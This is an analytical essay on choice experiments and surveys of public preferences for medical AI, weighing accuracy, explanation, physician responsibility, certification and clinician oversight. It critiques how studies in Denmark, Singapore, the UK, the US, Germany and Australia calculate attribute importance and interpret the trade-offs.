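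The figures are also averages across people, and very different groups can have the same average. For example, a fully explained system that performs as well as a physician has an average advantage of 1.356 over a black box that performs significantly better, with everything else equal. A person with average part-worths would therefore choose the explained system with a probability of about 80 per cent. But if the explained system had an advantage of 3.7 for half of the respondents and the black box had an advantage of 1 for the other half, only 62 per cent of the whole group would choose the explained system, even though its average advantage would still be about 1.35. To predict how many people will choose an option, a researcher should calculate the probability for each respondent and then average the probabilities.

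The Danish respondents did differ, at least in how much weight they gave performance. On the measure Ploug and colleagues used to compare groups, the average weight for performance was 0.319, but it was 0.179 among the least educated respondents and 0.659 among the most educated. Younger people and city dwellers also gave it more weight. Ploug and colleagues say that none of these differences fundamentally changes the order of the attributes. That seems right for responsibility and explanation, but the most educated group's weight for performance is slightly above the sample's average weight for discrimination testing, 0.602.

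None of this gives a switching point, because the levels of performance were not numbers. Suppose a study found that each additional percentage point of accuracy adds 0.10 to a system's utility and an explanation adds 0.80. The switching point for the explanation would then be 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 percentage points, as long as each point of accuracy is worth the same. Ploug and colleagues avoided percentages because people may find them hard to understand and because they can suggest more precision than anyone has. Those are fair reasons, but without percentages we can't tell how large an improvement respondents had in mind, which is also a problem in the survey by Busch and colleagues.

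### Relative importance

Published studies often lead with each attribute's relative importance, which is its range as a percentage of the sum of all the ranges. The Danish ranges add up to 7.898, so responsibility has an importance of 3.800 / 7.898 = 48.1 per cent, explanation 24.6 per cent, discrimination testing 15.2 per cent and performance 7.4 per cent. Ploug and colleagues report 46.8, 27.3, 14.8 and 6.6 per cent for the same attributes.

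Small gaps like these usually arise because researchers calculate importance for each person and then average the results, whereas the calculation above starts from average part-worths. Sawtooth Software recommends working person by person. In its example, half of the respondents strongly prefer Coke and the other half Pepsi, so the average part-worths are tied and brand seems not to matter to anyone. The same could happen with the severity of disease, since some people may want AI only for minor illnesses and others for all illnesses or none. A range of 0.120 could mean that the Danes were indifferent to severity or that they disagreed about it.

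But the Danish gap seems to have another cause. All six published percentages match a different calculation, which divides the part-worth of each attribute's best level by the total for all the best levels. For responsibility, this gives 1.900 / 4.058 = 46.8 per cent. If every attribute had two levels, this method would give the same percentages as the ranges, because the best level's part-worth would always be half of the range. With three levels, it can be more or less than half. The best level's part-worth is 1.106 for explanation, more than half of the range, and 0.267 for performance, less than half. The published percentages are therefore slightly higher for explanation and slightly lower for performance than those calculated from the ranges, but the order of the attributes is the same.

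### The replication in Singapore

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the experiment in Singapore with an adapted version of the Danish questionnaire. Two researchers from the Danish study, including Ploug, worked on this one too. Between August and October 2023, 596 members of a standing opinion panel completed the survey, 47 per cent of those invited. The table compares the importance of each attribute in per cent. The approximate values for Singapore are inferred from its subgroup results.

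| Attribute | Denmark, as published | Denmark, from the ranges | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 46.8 | 48.1 | 31.5 |
| Explanation | 27.3 | 24.6 | 27.7 |
| Discrimination testing | 14.8 | 15.2 | 15.9 |
| Performance | 6.6 | 7.4 | about 9 |
| Severity of disease | 1.5 | 1.5 | about 11 |
| Type of decision | 3.0 | 3.1 | about 5 |

The same three attributes mattered most, in the same order, and performance again mattered little. This is reassuring because the two populations felt quite differently about AI. In Singapore, 51 per cent had some or a lot of fear that AI would unintentionally harm people, compared with 24 per cent in Denmark. Singaporeans were also more likely to expect at least some improvement in quality of life from AI (62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent of Danes).

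Responsibility led explanation by about 4 percentage points in Singapore, compared with almost 20 in Denmark. Some of this difference may come from the method of calculating importance. Toh and colleagues correlate importance with each respondent's age, so they must have calculated it person by person. With this method, an attribute gains importance whenever individuals care about it, even if they want opposite things, and the other attributes' shares fall because the percentages must add up to 100. That could explain why severity has an importance of about 11 per cent in Singapore and 1.5 per cent in Denmark. Culture or timing may also contribute, since the Danish study appeared before the launch of ChatGPT and the Singaporeans answered after it. To know how much of the difference is real, someone would have to calculate both sets of results in the same way.

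Toh and colleagues also conclude that Singaporeans preferred explainability to the doctor's responsibility, because "can be explained like a doctor's" had the highest part-worth of any level. Sawtooth Software warns against comparing single levels of different attributes in this way. Suppose the part-worths for responsibility are 1.5 and −1.5, and those for explanation are 1.6, −0.6 and −1.0. Explanation has the highest single value, but going from the worst level to the best adds 3.0 for responsibility and only 2.6 for explanation. The importance figures, which put responsibility first, are the better guide.

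Only 17 respondents were Malay, and Toh and colleagues weighted the data so that these 17 represented 13.5 per cent of the population. The results therefore provide little evidence about Malay Singaporeans in particular.

### Why importance depends on the levels

Relative importance measures how much difference an attribute makes between the worst and best levels on offer. A researcher can therefore change an attribute's importance by choosing a wider or narrower range of levels, as Sawtooth Software's *Importances* warns. In both studies, the worst level of performance was as good as a doctor, so the figures from the two countries don't show that people care little about how well a medical AI performs.

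The Danish figures can show how large the effect might be. Suppose Ploug and colleagues had added the level "clearly worse than a physician", and its part-worth had been 3 below that of equal performance. The 3 is invented, but it is smaller than the drop in part-worth when responsibility moves from a physician to the AI system. If the other ranges stayed the same, the range for performance would grow from 0.586 to 3.586 and the sum of all the ranges to 10.898. Even though nobody's preferences had changed, the importance of performance would rise from 7.4 to 32.9 per cent, while explanation would fall from 24.6 to 17.8 per cent and responsibility from 48.1 to 34.9 per cent.

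Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight. They left them out because they did not expect hospitals to introduce AI that does significantly worse than physicians, and because health professionals would probably resist it. The resulting performance range is sensible for a hospital choosing between well-tested systems, but it fits less well with an app that a patient uses at home when the next free dermatologist appointment is two months away. The patient may have to decide whether an AI that is somewhat worse than the dermatologist is better than nothing.

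Responsibility, by contrast, had about the widest possible range, from a physician to no human. Many respondents may have found it absurd to hold a computer program responsible. If the worse level had been "the hospital is responsible", the range might well have been smaller. Some respondents may also have doubted that the AI was as good as a doctor and chosen the responsible physician as a precaution. Part of their concern about performance would then have been measured as concern about responsibility.

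The number of levels also affects an attribute's importance. *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels* (Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein, 1990) found that adding intermediate levels can make an attribute more important even when its range stays the same. In the experiment reported in *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* (Verlegh, Schifferstein and Wittink, 2002), adding two intermediate levels raised importance about as much as tripling the range. In Denmark and Singapore, explanation and performance had three levels and the other attributes had two. The extra level may have slightly raised the importance of explanation relative to responsibility, which still ranked first. It cannot account for explanation ranking above performance, because both had three levels.

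The replication by Toh and colleagues used the same levels, so it cannot show whether performance had low importance because its range was narrow. If that is the reason, performance should have low importance in any country where researchers use that range. Toh and colleagues also mention an American study in which people put accuracy before explanation when they had to choose between them.

Gonzalez advises researchers to report exactly how they calculated importance, and notes that a low value does not mean an attribute is unimportant in general. Researchers can more safely report what people would give up for a specific change, such as giving up a full explanation to move performance from "equal" to "significantly better". Adding a worse level to an attribute does not change that comparison in the model, although people may answer somewhat differently when they see other options.

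A researcher can also test how much the range of levels affects the results. In *Stakeholder preferences on digital health in Germany*, a plan for a study of digital health products, the highest monthly cost shown to half of the participants will be €10 more than the highest shown to the other half. For medical AI, one group of respondents could see only systems that are at least as good as a doctor, while a second group of the same size also sees some that are worse. If explanation is less important in the second group but both groots give up the same amount of accuracy for it, the importance differs only because of the levels shown.

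## Finding out whether people put accuracy before explanation

People in the Danish and Singaporean experiments cared more about getting an explanation than about better performance, at least when all the systems were as good as a doctor. In other studies, most people gave up the explanation to get a more accurate system. The results may differ because the people really had different preferences or only because researchers asked them different questions, and few of the studies are similar enough to tell which.

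### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses and discuss a policy question for several days before voting on it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how two juries voted in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, who sat for five days and received £500 each. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and comfort with automated decisions.

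On the first two days, the jurors heard about data protection law and about the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, with one witness arguing for each side. They then considered four decisions: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each decision, they voted on which of three AI systems the organisation should use. The accuracy figures below come from *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, which commissioned the juries with a patient-safety research centre.

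| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Expert system | Random forest (many decision trees combined) | Deep learning |
| Accuracy | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Compared with a human expert | Worse | Equal | Better |
| Explanation | Full: anyone can trace the reasoning from start to end | Partial: it is known which variables matter, but not how | None |

The jurors voted very differently on the medical decisions than on the other two. The last column gives the number of jurors who said it was very or fairly important for the individual to receive an explanation.

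| Decision | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Called an explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) | 10 (28%) |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) | 13 (36%) |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) | 24 (67%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) | 26 (72%) |

Because each system's accuracy was stated, the votes put limits on the jurors' switching points. A juror who voted for C in the stroke case would not give up 10 percentage points of accuracy for a partial explanation, or 20 for a full one, but she might have given up 3. No system was both fully explained and as good as a human expert, an option that many people would like. Anyone who wanted a full explanation had to accept a system that was worse than the experts it would replace, which may be why A received only one vote in the two medical cases.

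The jurors' reasons largely concerned how a person could use an explanation. In the stroke case, they thought a fast, accurate diagnosis would save lives and the explanation could come later. Some noted that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. In the kidney case, they felt patients mainly needed to know that they had a match, and one group compared this to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one to challenge the decision or change his behaviour. Jurors also cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted there was a single best person for a job.

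The lottery comparison fits the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient whom the system passes over is in much the same position as the rejected job applicant and may well want to know why. A few jurors raised problems of this kind. One pointed out that the data would favour people already in better health, and others asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis. A study that describes only the successful patient will probably underestimate how many people want an explanation.

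Some jurors called an explanation important and then voted for the system without one. In the kidney case, 13 jurors called it important but only 3 voted for A or B, the systems with some explanation, so at least 10 of the 13 must have chosen C, which had none. In the stroke case, at least 5 of 10 must have done the same. For the other two decisions, slightly more jurors voted for a system with some explanation than had called an explanation important. Jurors' ratings were therefore a poor guide to their votes when they thought accuracy could save a life.

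Jurors who have talked to each other for days do not vote independently. For the medical votes, this is a bigger worry than the small sample, because the votes were so lopsided. Both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators, yet on recruitment the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry voted for B. The two juries agreed on the medical decisions, which is some reassurance.

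It is harder to rule out that the choice of witnesses affected the votes, a possibility van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge. For the medical decisions, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. For the other decisions, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems and not be subject to them. A patient waiting for a kidney can argue powerfully for accuracy, but jurors didn't hear from a rejected job applicant, who might have argued for explanations.

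### Seven studies of ratings and trade-offs

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) also found a preference for accuracy, but its participants answered online and never discussed the question. Its seven studies included 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Some studies asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how important it was that people could understand the AI's decisions. Others made participants trade this against accuracy. In the table, "scarce" means that the AI decides who gets something in short supply.

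| Study | Participants | Task | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 170 (US) | Rate the importance of an explanation for 20 uses of AI | Median 4, whether the AI advised or decided |
| 1B | 258 (US, representative) | Same, with the AI always deciding | Average 3.70; high stakes +1.49, scarce +0.58 |
| 1C | 246 (UK, representative) | Same as 1B | Average 3.68; high stakes +1.52, scarce +0.57 |
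| 2 | 84 (US) | Rate five uses, each with low or high stakes and scarcity | High stakes +0.85, scarce +0.49 |
| 3A | 261 (US, representative) | Rate the same five uses at 60, 70, 80 and 90% accuracy | Average at least 3.72 at every accuracy |
| 3B | 112 (US) | Place a slider between accuracy and explanation | Average on the accuracy side, further for high stakes and scarcity |
| 3C | 1,344 (US, representative) | Same slider, but each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity | Same pattern, with smaller effects |

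Study 1A randomly assigned participants to read about AI that advised a person or AI that decided on the person's behalf. In the medical example, the AI either recommended to a doctor what disease a patient might have or established it for the doctor. The odds of a higher importance rating were 1.23 times as great when the AI decided (95 per cent confidence interval 0.90 to 1.67). The difference was not statistically significant, but a moderate one remains possible. Participants may also have missed the change because the two wordings are so similar. The result does not contradict the importance of a responsible physician in Denmark, because Nussberger and colleagues tested whether a human decision-maker makes people care less about explanations, not whether people want a human decision-maker.

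In the first three studies, nearly all the uses that involved scarcity also had high stakes, so it was hard to tell which one made people want explanations. Study 2 varied the two separately. Participants saw four versions of each of five decisions: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving standby passengers a seat. Both high stakes and scarcity made participants consider an explanation more important, and neither effect depended on the other. The standardised effects (the differences divided by the typical spread of answers) were 0.33 for stakes and 0.19 for scarcity.

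In Study 3A, participants rated how important an explanation was without having to give up accuracy for it. They rated it slightly less important for more accurate systems, but the rating stayed well above the midpoint even for systems that were 90 per cent accurate. In Studies 3B and 3C, participants used a slider to show their preference between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and the reverse. On average, they placed the slider 0.36 from the midpoint towards accuracy in 3B and 0.32 in 3C.

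This preference is mild. The published test statistics imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4 in both studies, so the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, and many participants must have leaned towards explanation. This is surprising, because one end of the slider was an AI that is never right. Participants may have read the midpoint as a reasonable compromise between accuracy and explainability and moved a little from there, which would not amount to choosing a black box.

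High stakes moved the average a further 0.42 towards accuracy in 3B and 0.28 in 3C. Scarcity moved it by 0.30 and 0.15. Nussberger and colleagues report standardised effects of 0.12 and 0.06 for stakes, but these look too low, since dividing the differences by 1.4 gives about 0.3 and 0.2. Either way, the effects are small, and they were smaller when participants could not compare versions. In a further experiment that did not mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, only stakes still had a significant effect.

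So high stakes made people rate explanations as more important and also made them readier to give explanations up for accuracy. Both can happen if high stakes add more to the value of accuracy than to the value of explanations. Suppose that, in a low-stakes decision, an explanation adds 2 to a system's utility and a gain in accuracy adds 3. In a high-stakes decision, the explanation adds 4 and the same gain in accuracy adds 7. The explanation is worth twice as much as before, but the gain in accuracy now adds 3 more than the explanation does, instead of 1 more. A researcher who only asked for ratings would correctly find that people care more about explanations when the stakes are high, but might wrongly conclude that high-stakes systems should sacrifice accuracy to provide them.

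Nussberger and colleagues warn that they may have inflated the value of accuracy by defining it as making fewer mistakes. A further problem for medical AI is that the only medical use in the trade-off studies was allocating vaccines, which is not much like diagnosing an illness.

### A skin cancer survey with a different order for patients and doctors

In a German-language survey published in 2024, 178 patients and 115 dermatologists chose between AI systems for diagnosing skin cancer. The survey used an adaptive choice experiment, in which software bases later questions on a person's earlier answers and identifies the levels of a feature that the person would never accept. For patients, explainability accounted for 26.6 per cent of the total importance and accuracy for 20.6 per cent. The gap was wider among patients who had already used AI, at 29.5 against 16.0 per cent. But dermatologists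 put accuracy first, at 33 per cent, and explainability second, at 20 per cent. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, contrast the patients' answers with the votes of the British juries.

Respondents saw three levels of accuracy (worse than, equal to, or better than the average dermatologist) and five levels of explainability. At the best level of explainability, the AI showed the criteria it had used and the relevant parts of the image. At the worst, it gave no explanation of individual cases, and a clinical trial had failed to show that it focused on biologically relevant structures. A patient who avoided this level may have wanted proof that the system works, which is a different safeguard from an explanation. The next level up also offered no explanation of individual cases, but the trial had shown that the AI focused on the right structures. The difference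 between these two levels would show how much of the importance respondents gave to "explainability" was about evidence that the system works.

A separate attribute described who could trace the AI's assessment, that is, understand and follow it. Hekler and Buettner report that 41.6 per cent of patients would not rely on a system that neither they nor their clinician could trace, and that 48 per cent of the dermatologists found such a system unacceptable. These are large minorities, and a hospital that wants to introduce a black box should take them seriously, although more than half of each group did not rule out such a system. The figures don't show how many patients would be content as long as their dermatologist understood the system, because the wording specifies that the clinician can't follow it either.

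Many of the patients had had melanoma. They knew more than most people about what a missed diagnosis means, and they may have been more used to discussing their results in detail with a doctor. It is hard to guess which way this changed the ranking.

### The 27 choice-experiment papers

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 papers with choice experiments on AI in health care. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30 contexts compared, such as screening for breast cancer or managing depression. Four of the 17 come from a single Australian paper, which covered diagnosing and managing both heart disease and depression. Without that paper, effectiveness was the most important attribute in 13 of 26 contexts.

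This count is weaker evidence about accuracy and explanation than it seems, because many of the experiments did not include both. Five of the papers in which effectiveness ranked first had no attribute for explanation. In a South African study of 300 people, explainability ranked first of eight attributes, but effectiveness was not one of them. South Africans may value explanations highly, but this result cannot show that they value them more than accuracy. In a Chinese study of 396 patients that included both, effectiveness ranked first and explainability last.

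A fairer test uses only the papers that include both effectiveness and explainability as attributes, of which there are ten by Zhang and colleagues' published classification. Effectiveness came first in eight of them, responsibility in the other two (the Danish and Singaporean experiments), and explainability in none. This is the best available evidence that most people put accuracy before explanation when both are on offer. It is not conclusive, because the papers differ in their participants and in how large a difference in accuracy they offered. Clinicians in Ghana ranked effectiveness last, though their experiment had no explanation attribute.

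*Digital Natives' Preferences on Mobile Artificial Intelligence Apps for Skin Cancer Diagnostics* (Haggenmüller, Krieghoff-Henning and colleagues, 2021), one of the eight papers, surveyed young adults about apps that check the skin for cancer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 728 respondents put effectiveness first and privacy last. The 2024 skin cancer survey, which some of the same researchers worked on, had the opposite result. Age may explain this, but so may the setting (an app rather than a system in a clinic) or the levels that respondents saw.

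### Testing the possible causes

The table lists the main studies in which people had to weigh accuracy against an explanation, with two features of each study that might have influenced its result.

| Study | Description of accuracy | Least accurate option | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Veer and colleagues, medical decisions | Percentages | Worse than a human expert | Accuracy, by a wide margin |
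| Nussberger and colleagues, 3B and 3C | Words | Not at all accurate | Accuracy, by a small margin |
| Skin cancer survey of 2024, dermatologists | Words | Worse than the average dermatologist | Accuracy |
| Skin cancer survey of 2024, patients | Words | Worse than the average dermatologist | Explanation, by a small margin |
| Busch and colleagues | Words | A high degree of accuracy | Explanation |
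| Danish and Singaporean experiments | Words | As good as a doctor | Explanation |

**The range of accuracy** among the systems compared fits this pattern best. Participants clearly favored explanation only where every system was accurate, and they usually favored accuracy where some systems performed poorly. The results may not conflict. A patient willing to give up 5 percentage points of accuracy for an explanation would have voted for the black box in the stroke case, where it was 10 points more accurate than the next system, but would have chosen the comprehensible system in the survey by Busch and colleagues if she pictured a gap of 2 points. Experiments on other products have shown directly that people give an attribute more weight when its range is wider. For medical AI, the only evidence is this comparison between studies, which also differ in other ways.

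The skin cancer patients are the exception, since they put explanation first even though some of the systems were worse than a dermatologist. Explainability had five levels and accuracy only three, which may have inflated explainability's importance. But the dermatologists saw the same levels as the patients and ranked accuracy above explainability. Neither the range nor the number of levels can account for that difference, so it is reasonably direct evidence that priorities depend on who is asked.

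Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about ranges in the opposite direction. In one Chinese experiment, the time to a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes, while accuracy ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, and no hospital would buy a system that is only 60 per cent accurate.

**Stating accuracy as a number instead of in words** might also lead people to put accuracy first, because "95 per cent" is easier to act on than "higher accuracy". This is a guess, since none of these studies gave percentages to some respondents and words to others, and the dermatologists put accuracy first when given only words. Stronger evidence exists that the size of the number matters. In a survey cited by Hekler and Buettner, 76.6 per cent of participants felt uncomfortable with an unexplained AI that was 90 per cent accurate, and 57.8 per cent with one that was more than 98 per cent accurate. Hekler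 and Buettner take this as a sign that patients want explanations even if the AI is less accurate, but participants only rated their comfort and did not have to choose between the systems.

Respondents may also not believe the accuracy figures they are given. Bansak and Paulson, in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for bank loans and pretrial release, using descriptions that included error rates. On average, people preferred humans even when performance was the same, largely because some respondents believed that humans do better in the real world. Similarly, a patient who doubts that a black box is right 95 times in 100 may choose the explained system because she thinks it is more accurate. Researchers could ask respondents afterwards how accurate they think each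 system would be in practice, which would help to detect this.

What researchers can conclude depends on whether a study makes people choose between accuracy and explanation. Studies 3A and 3C by Nussberger and colleagues used the same five decisions and representative American samples. Participants rated explanations as important at every level of accuracy when the two did not conflict, but leaned towards accuracy when they did. Because the studies used separate samples and different response scales, the comparison shows that high ratings for explanation are compatible with a preference for accuracy, but not that the conflict changed anyone's mind. Van der Veer and colleagues make a similar point about a survey of 170 physicians, in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI but did not have to give up any accuracy for it.

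Having to choose between accuracy and explanation cannot alone account for the disagreement, because the patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues also faced that choice, and most of them chose the comprehensible system.

**Deliberation** is another possible explanation. Five days of evidence could well have changed the jurors' minds, but nobody asked them to choose between the three systems before the juries began. The closest evidence comes from the selection process, when organisers asked how comfortable they were with leaving more decisions to automated systems as these become more accurate. Of the 36 jurors, 23 were not very or not at all comfortable with this. At least 18 of the 23 later voted for the black box in the stroke case, since only 5 jurors voted against it. They may have changed their minds, or they may have been thinking of automation without a doctor when they answered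 the selection question and of a system in a hospital full of doctors when they voted. Nussberger and colleagues found a preference for accuracy without any deliberation, but deliberation might explain why the juries' preference was so much stronger. To find out, researchers would have to put the same choice to jurors on the first and last days, and to a similar group who hear no evidence.

The idea that the medical setting matters has the most direct support, because the same jurors chose between the same three systems in all four cases. For the medical decisions, 86 to 92 per cent preferred the black box, compared with 22 to 25 per cent for the others. Apart from the difference in witnesses, it is unclear which features of the medical cases mattered. ICO lists several that could, including how urgent the decision is, whether the person can change the factors behind it, and how much room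 there is for bias. High stakes alone can't be the reason, since a decision about prosecution is also serious and most jurors wanted an explanation for it.

The setting also can't explain why the medical studies disagree, unless the kind of medical decision matters. A stroke has to be treated within hours, while a patient with a suspicious mole usually has time to ask questions. That could explain why the juries and the skin cancer patients differed, but no study here has asked the same people about both situations.

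Another difference is that the jurors in the medical cases said which system the National Health Service should choose, whereas Busch and colleagues asked patients which system they preferred. Someone choosing for a whole health service may think of the number of lives saved, but may want an explanation when the diagnosis is her own. Researchers could easily test whether this difference affects people's choices by asking half of the respondents to choose for the health service and the other half for themselves, with the same systems and accuracy figures.

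## Finding out which safeguards people want and whether one can replace another

Clinician review takes up a doctor's time with every patient. If a hospital's AI system reads 12,000 photographs of rashes a year and a dermatologist spends five minutes checking each diagnosis, the checks take 1,000 hours. An approval or certificate covers all 12,000 patients at once. A health system that is short of dermatologists therefore needs to know whether patients would accept a certified AI system without the check, because even a safe service does little good if patients stay away from it. Patients' preferences can't show whether it is safe to leave the dermatologist out, because that depends on how many of the AI's errors she would catch.

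A physician's responsibility for the decision ranked first in Denmark and Singapore, but those experiments did not offer official approval as an alternative.

### Six features of a visit about a rash

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, compared several safeguards in one choice experiment. They surveyed 3,000 American adults between December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a medical facility where a booth photographs the rash and an AI system gives an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of these visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

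All visits involved AI and cost the same. They varied randomly in the AI's performance and training data, whether a clinician was present, and whether the AI had FDA approval, certification by the Mayo Clinic (a famous American medical centre) or certification by the local hospital. None of the visits offered an explanation.

Because the features varied at random, researchers can compare how often people chose visits with and without a clinician, without estimating utilities. The difference is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute moves from its baseline level to another. Visits with and without a clinician had the same other features on average, so the difference must be due to the clinician.

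The AMCE for a clinician was 18.4 percentage points. Respondents had to choose one visit from each pair, so they chose half of all visits. If half of the visits had a clinician, respondents must have chosen about 59 per cent of those and 41 per cent of the rest. But in many pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so the clinician could not affect the choice. In pairs where only one visit had a clinician, respondents must have chosen that visit about 68 per cent of the time. When an attribute has two equally likely levels, this percentage is always 50 plus the AMCE.

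| Change in the visit | AMCE (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | 18.4 | 17.3 to 19.5 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Local hospital certification | 7.8 | 6.8 to 8.8 |
| Representative training data, instead of no information | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.1 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19.1 | 17.7 to 20.5 |
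| AI as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 | 23.4 to 26.2 |
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 | 31.0 to 33.9 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. This holds for the levels they used, but the lowest was an AI that does worse than a general practitioner. Improving from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), which is less than a clinician adds. A hospital that would only consider systems at least as good as a general practitioner should therefore expect the clinician to matter more than any further gain in accuracy.

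The figure for the clinician is hard to interpret because respondents read only that a clinician was or was not "present during the visit", which Bracic and colleagues treat as a stand-in for oversight of the AI. Some respondents may have wanted the clinician to check the diagnosis, and others may have wanted someone to talk to or to prescribe a cream. A dermatologist who checks photographs from another building might therefore add less than 18.4 points.

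The certifiers' names may also have mattered. The Mayo Clinic stood in for national laboratories that would test medical AI, but a new, unknown laboratory might reassure people less. Local certification added the least, although Bracic and colleagues point out that local review can show whether a system works in the places where patients will encounter it.

Respondents were no less likely to choose an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people than one with no information about its training data. Perhaps they assumed that undisclosed data would be just as skewed, or perhaps many didn't see why skewed data would be a problem. These explanations have different implications for disclosure, and a follow-up question about what respondents assumed could distinguish them.

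### Whether certificates can replace a clinician

In the table, FDA approval and local certification add up to 11.1 + 7.8 = 18.9 points, slightly more than the 18.4 points for a clinician. This sum does not by itself show that a hospital could obtain both, withdraw the clinician and lose nothing.

The sum suggests that a visit with both certificates and no clinician would be about as popular as a visit with a clinician and no certificates. But the manager wants to know how much patients would miss the clinician once the system has its certificates. The AMCE cannot show this because it averages the clinician's effect over visits with and without certificates, and that effect may be much larger for one kind of visit than for the other.

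The next table gives the percentage of visits that people choose in two invented groups.

| | Group A, no clinician | Group A, clinician | Group B, no clinician | Group B, clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificates | 24 | 58 | 40 | 42 |
| FDA approval and local certification | 58 | 60 | 42 | 76 |

In group A, a clinician adds 34 points to a visit without certificates but only 2 points to a visit with them. In group B, a clinician adds 2 points without certificates and 34 with them. The clinician's average effect (AMCE) is therefore 18 points in both groups, and so is that of the certificates. A study that reported only AMCEs would show no difference between the groups. But if the manager kept the certificates and withdrew the clinician, a visit would lose only 2 points in group A and 34 in group B.

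For group A, certificates and clinicians are substitutes, because each makes the other less valuable. These people may only want someone competent to have checked the AI. For group B, they are complements, and each is more valuable when the other is present. These people may think an approved system is useful only if the person using it understands it.

The groups differ in the interaction, which is what the clinician adds with certificates minus what she adds without them. It is 2 − 34 = −32 in group A and 34 − 2 = 32 in group B. If it were zero, a clinician would add 18 points whether or not the system had certificates. Certificates can substitute for a clinician only if the interaction is negative, and they can substitute fully only if the clinician also adds almost nothing once they are in place.

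Bracic and colleagues report only average effects and say that their design does not allow them to evaluate combinations of governance, such as FDA approval together with both certificates. But it may allow them to evaluate at least pairs of safeguards. If the levels varied independently, each of the four combinations of clinician and FDA approval appeared in about 9,000 of the 36,000 visits. The confidence interval for an interaction is about twice as wide as that for a two-level AMCE, so a reanalysis could probably estimate this interaction to within about 2 points, which would be enough to tell group A from group B.

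A new study should show all four combinations equally often and include the interaction in its planned analysis. Before collecting data, the researchers should also decide how small a loss would count as negligible, say 3 points. They could then claim that certificates replace a clinician if the whole confidence interval for the loss lay below 3 points. A statistically non-significant loss wouldn't support the claim, because a small study can easily miss a large loss. Estimating an interaction as precisely as an AMCE takes about four times as many answers.

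A ceiling effect can make one safeguard look like a substitute for another. If people already choose 95 per cent of the certified visits, adding a clinician cannot raise that figure by more than 5 percentage points, however much people want one. Researchers can guard against this by estimating the interaction between the safeguards in utilities as well as percentages, and by avoiding visits that nearly everyone prefers.

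Bracic and colleagues did not let respondents refuse both visits, so we don't know how many would have left a facility with no clinician. If certificates replaced the clinician for most people but 10 per cent still refused to come without a clinician, the hospital could keep one for them and save most of the 1,000 hours.

### What people would give up for human oversight

Several other choice experiments estimate how much people would give up to keep a human involved. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 802 Australians aged 40 to 74, all but one of them women. In Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. Respondents chose between screening programmes that used AI in four different ways, and the study measured how much longer they would wait for results to get the kind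 of programme they preferred.

The table compares three uses of AI with a programme in which two specialists read every mammogram and can see the AI's result. The last column adds the value of the largest improvement in accuracy on offer, from an AI more accurate than 75 per cent of radiologists to one more accurate than all of them. Each percentage point was worth 0.022, so 25 points are worth 25 × 0.022 = 0.55.

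| Use of AI | Change in utility | Faster results needed to make up for it | Change in utility with the most accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one of the two specialists | −0.300 | 10 days | +0.25 |
| AI decides which mammograms specialists need to read | −0.628 | 21 days | −0.08 |
| AI alone | −1.153 | 39 days | −0.60 |

Better accuracy more than makes up for losing one specialist and roughly makes up for using AI to sort mammograms, but it does not make up for losing both specialists. Faster results cannot make up for that either. The usual wait is 14 days, so results cannot come 39 days sooner. Pearce and colleagues offered waits between 2 days and 2 weeks, and the figures of 21 and 39 days come from extending the estimated value of a day far beyond that range. They are best read as a sign that no possible time saving would be enough.

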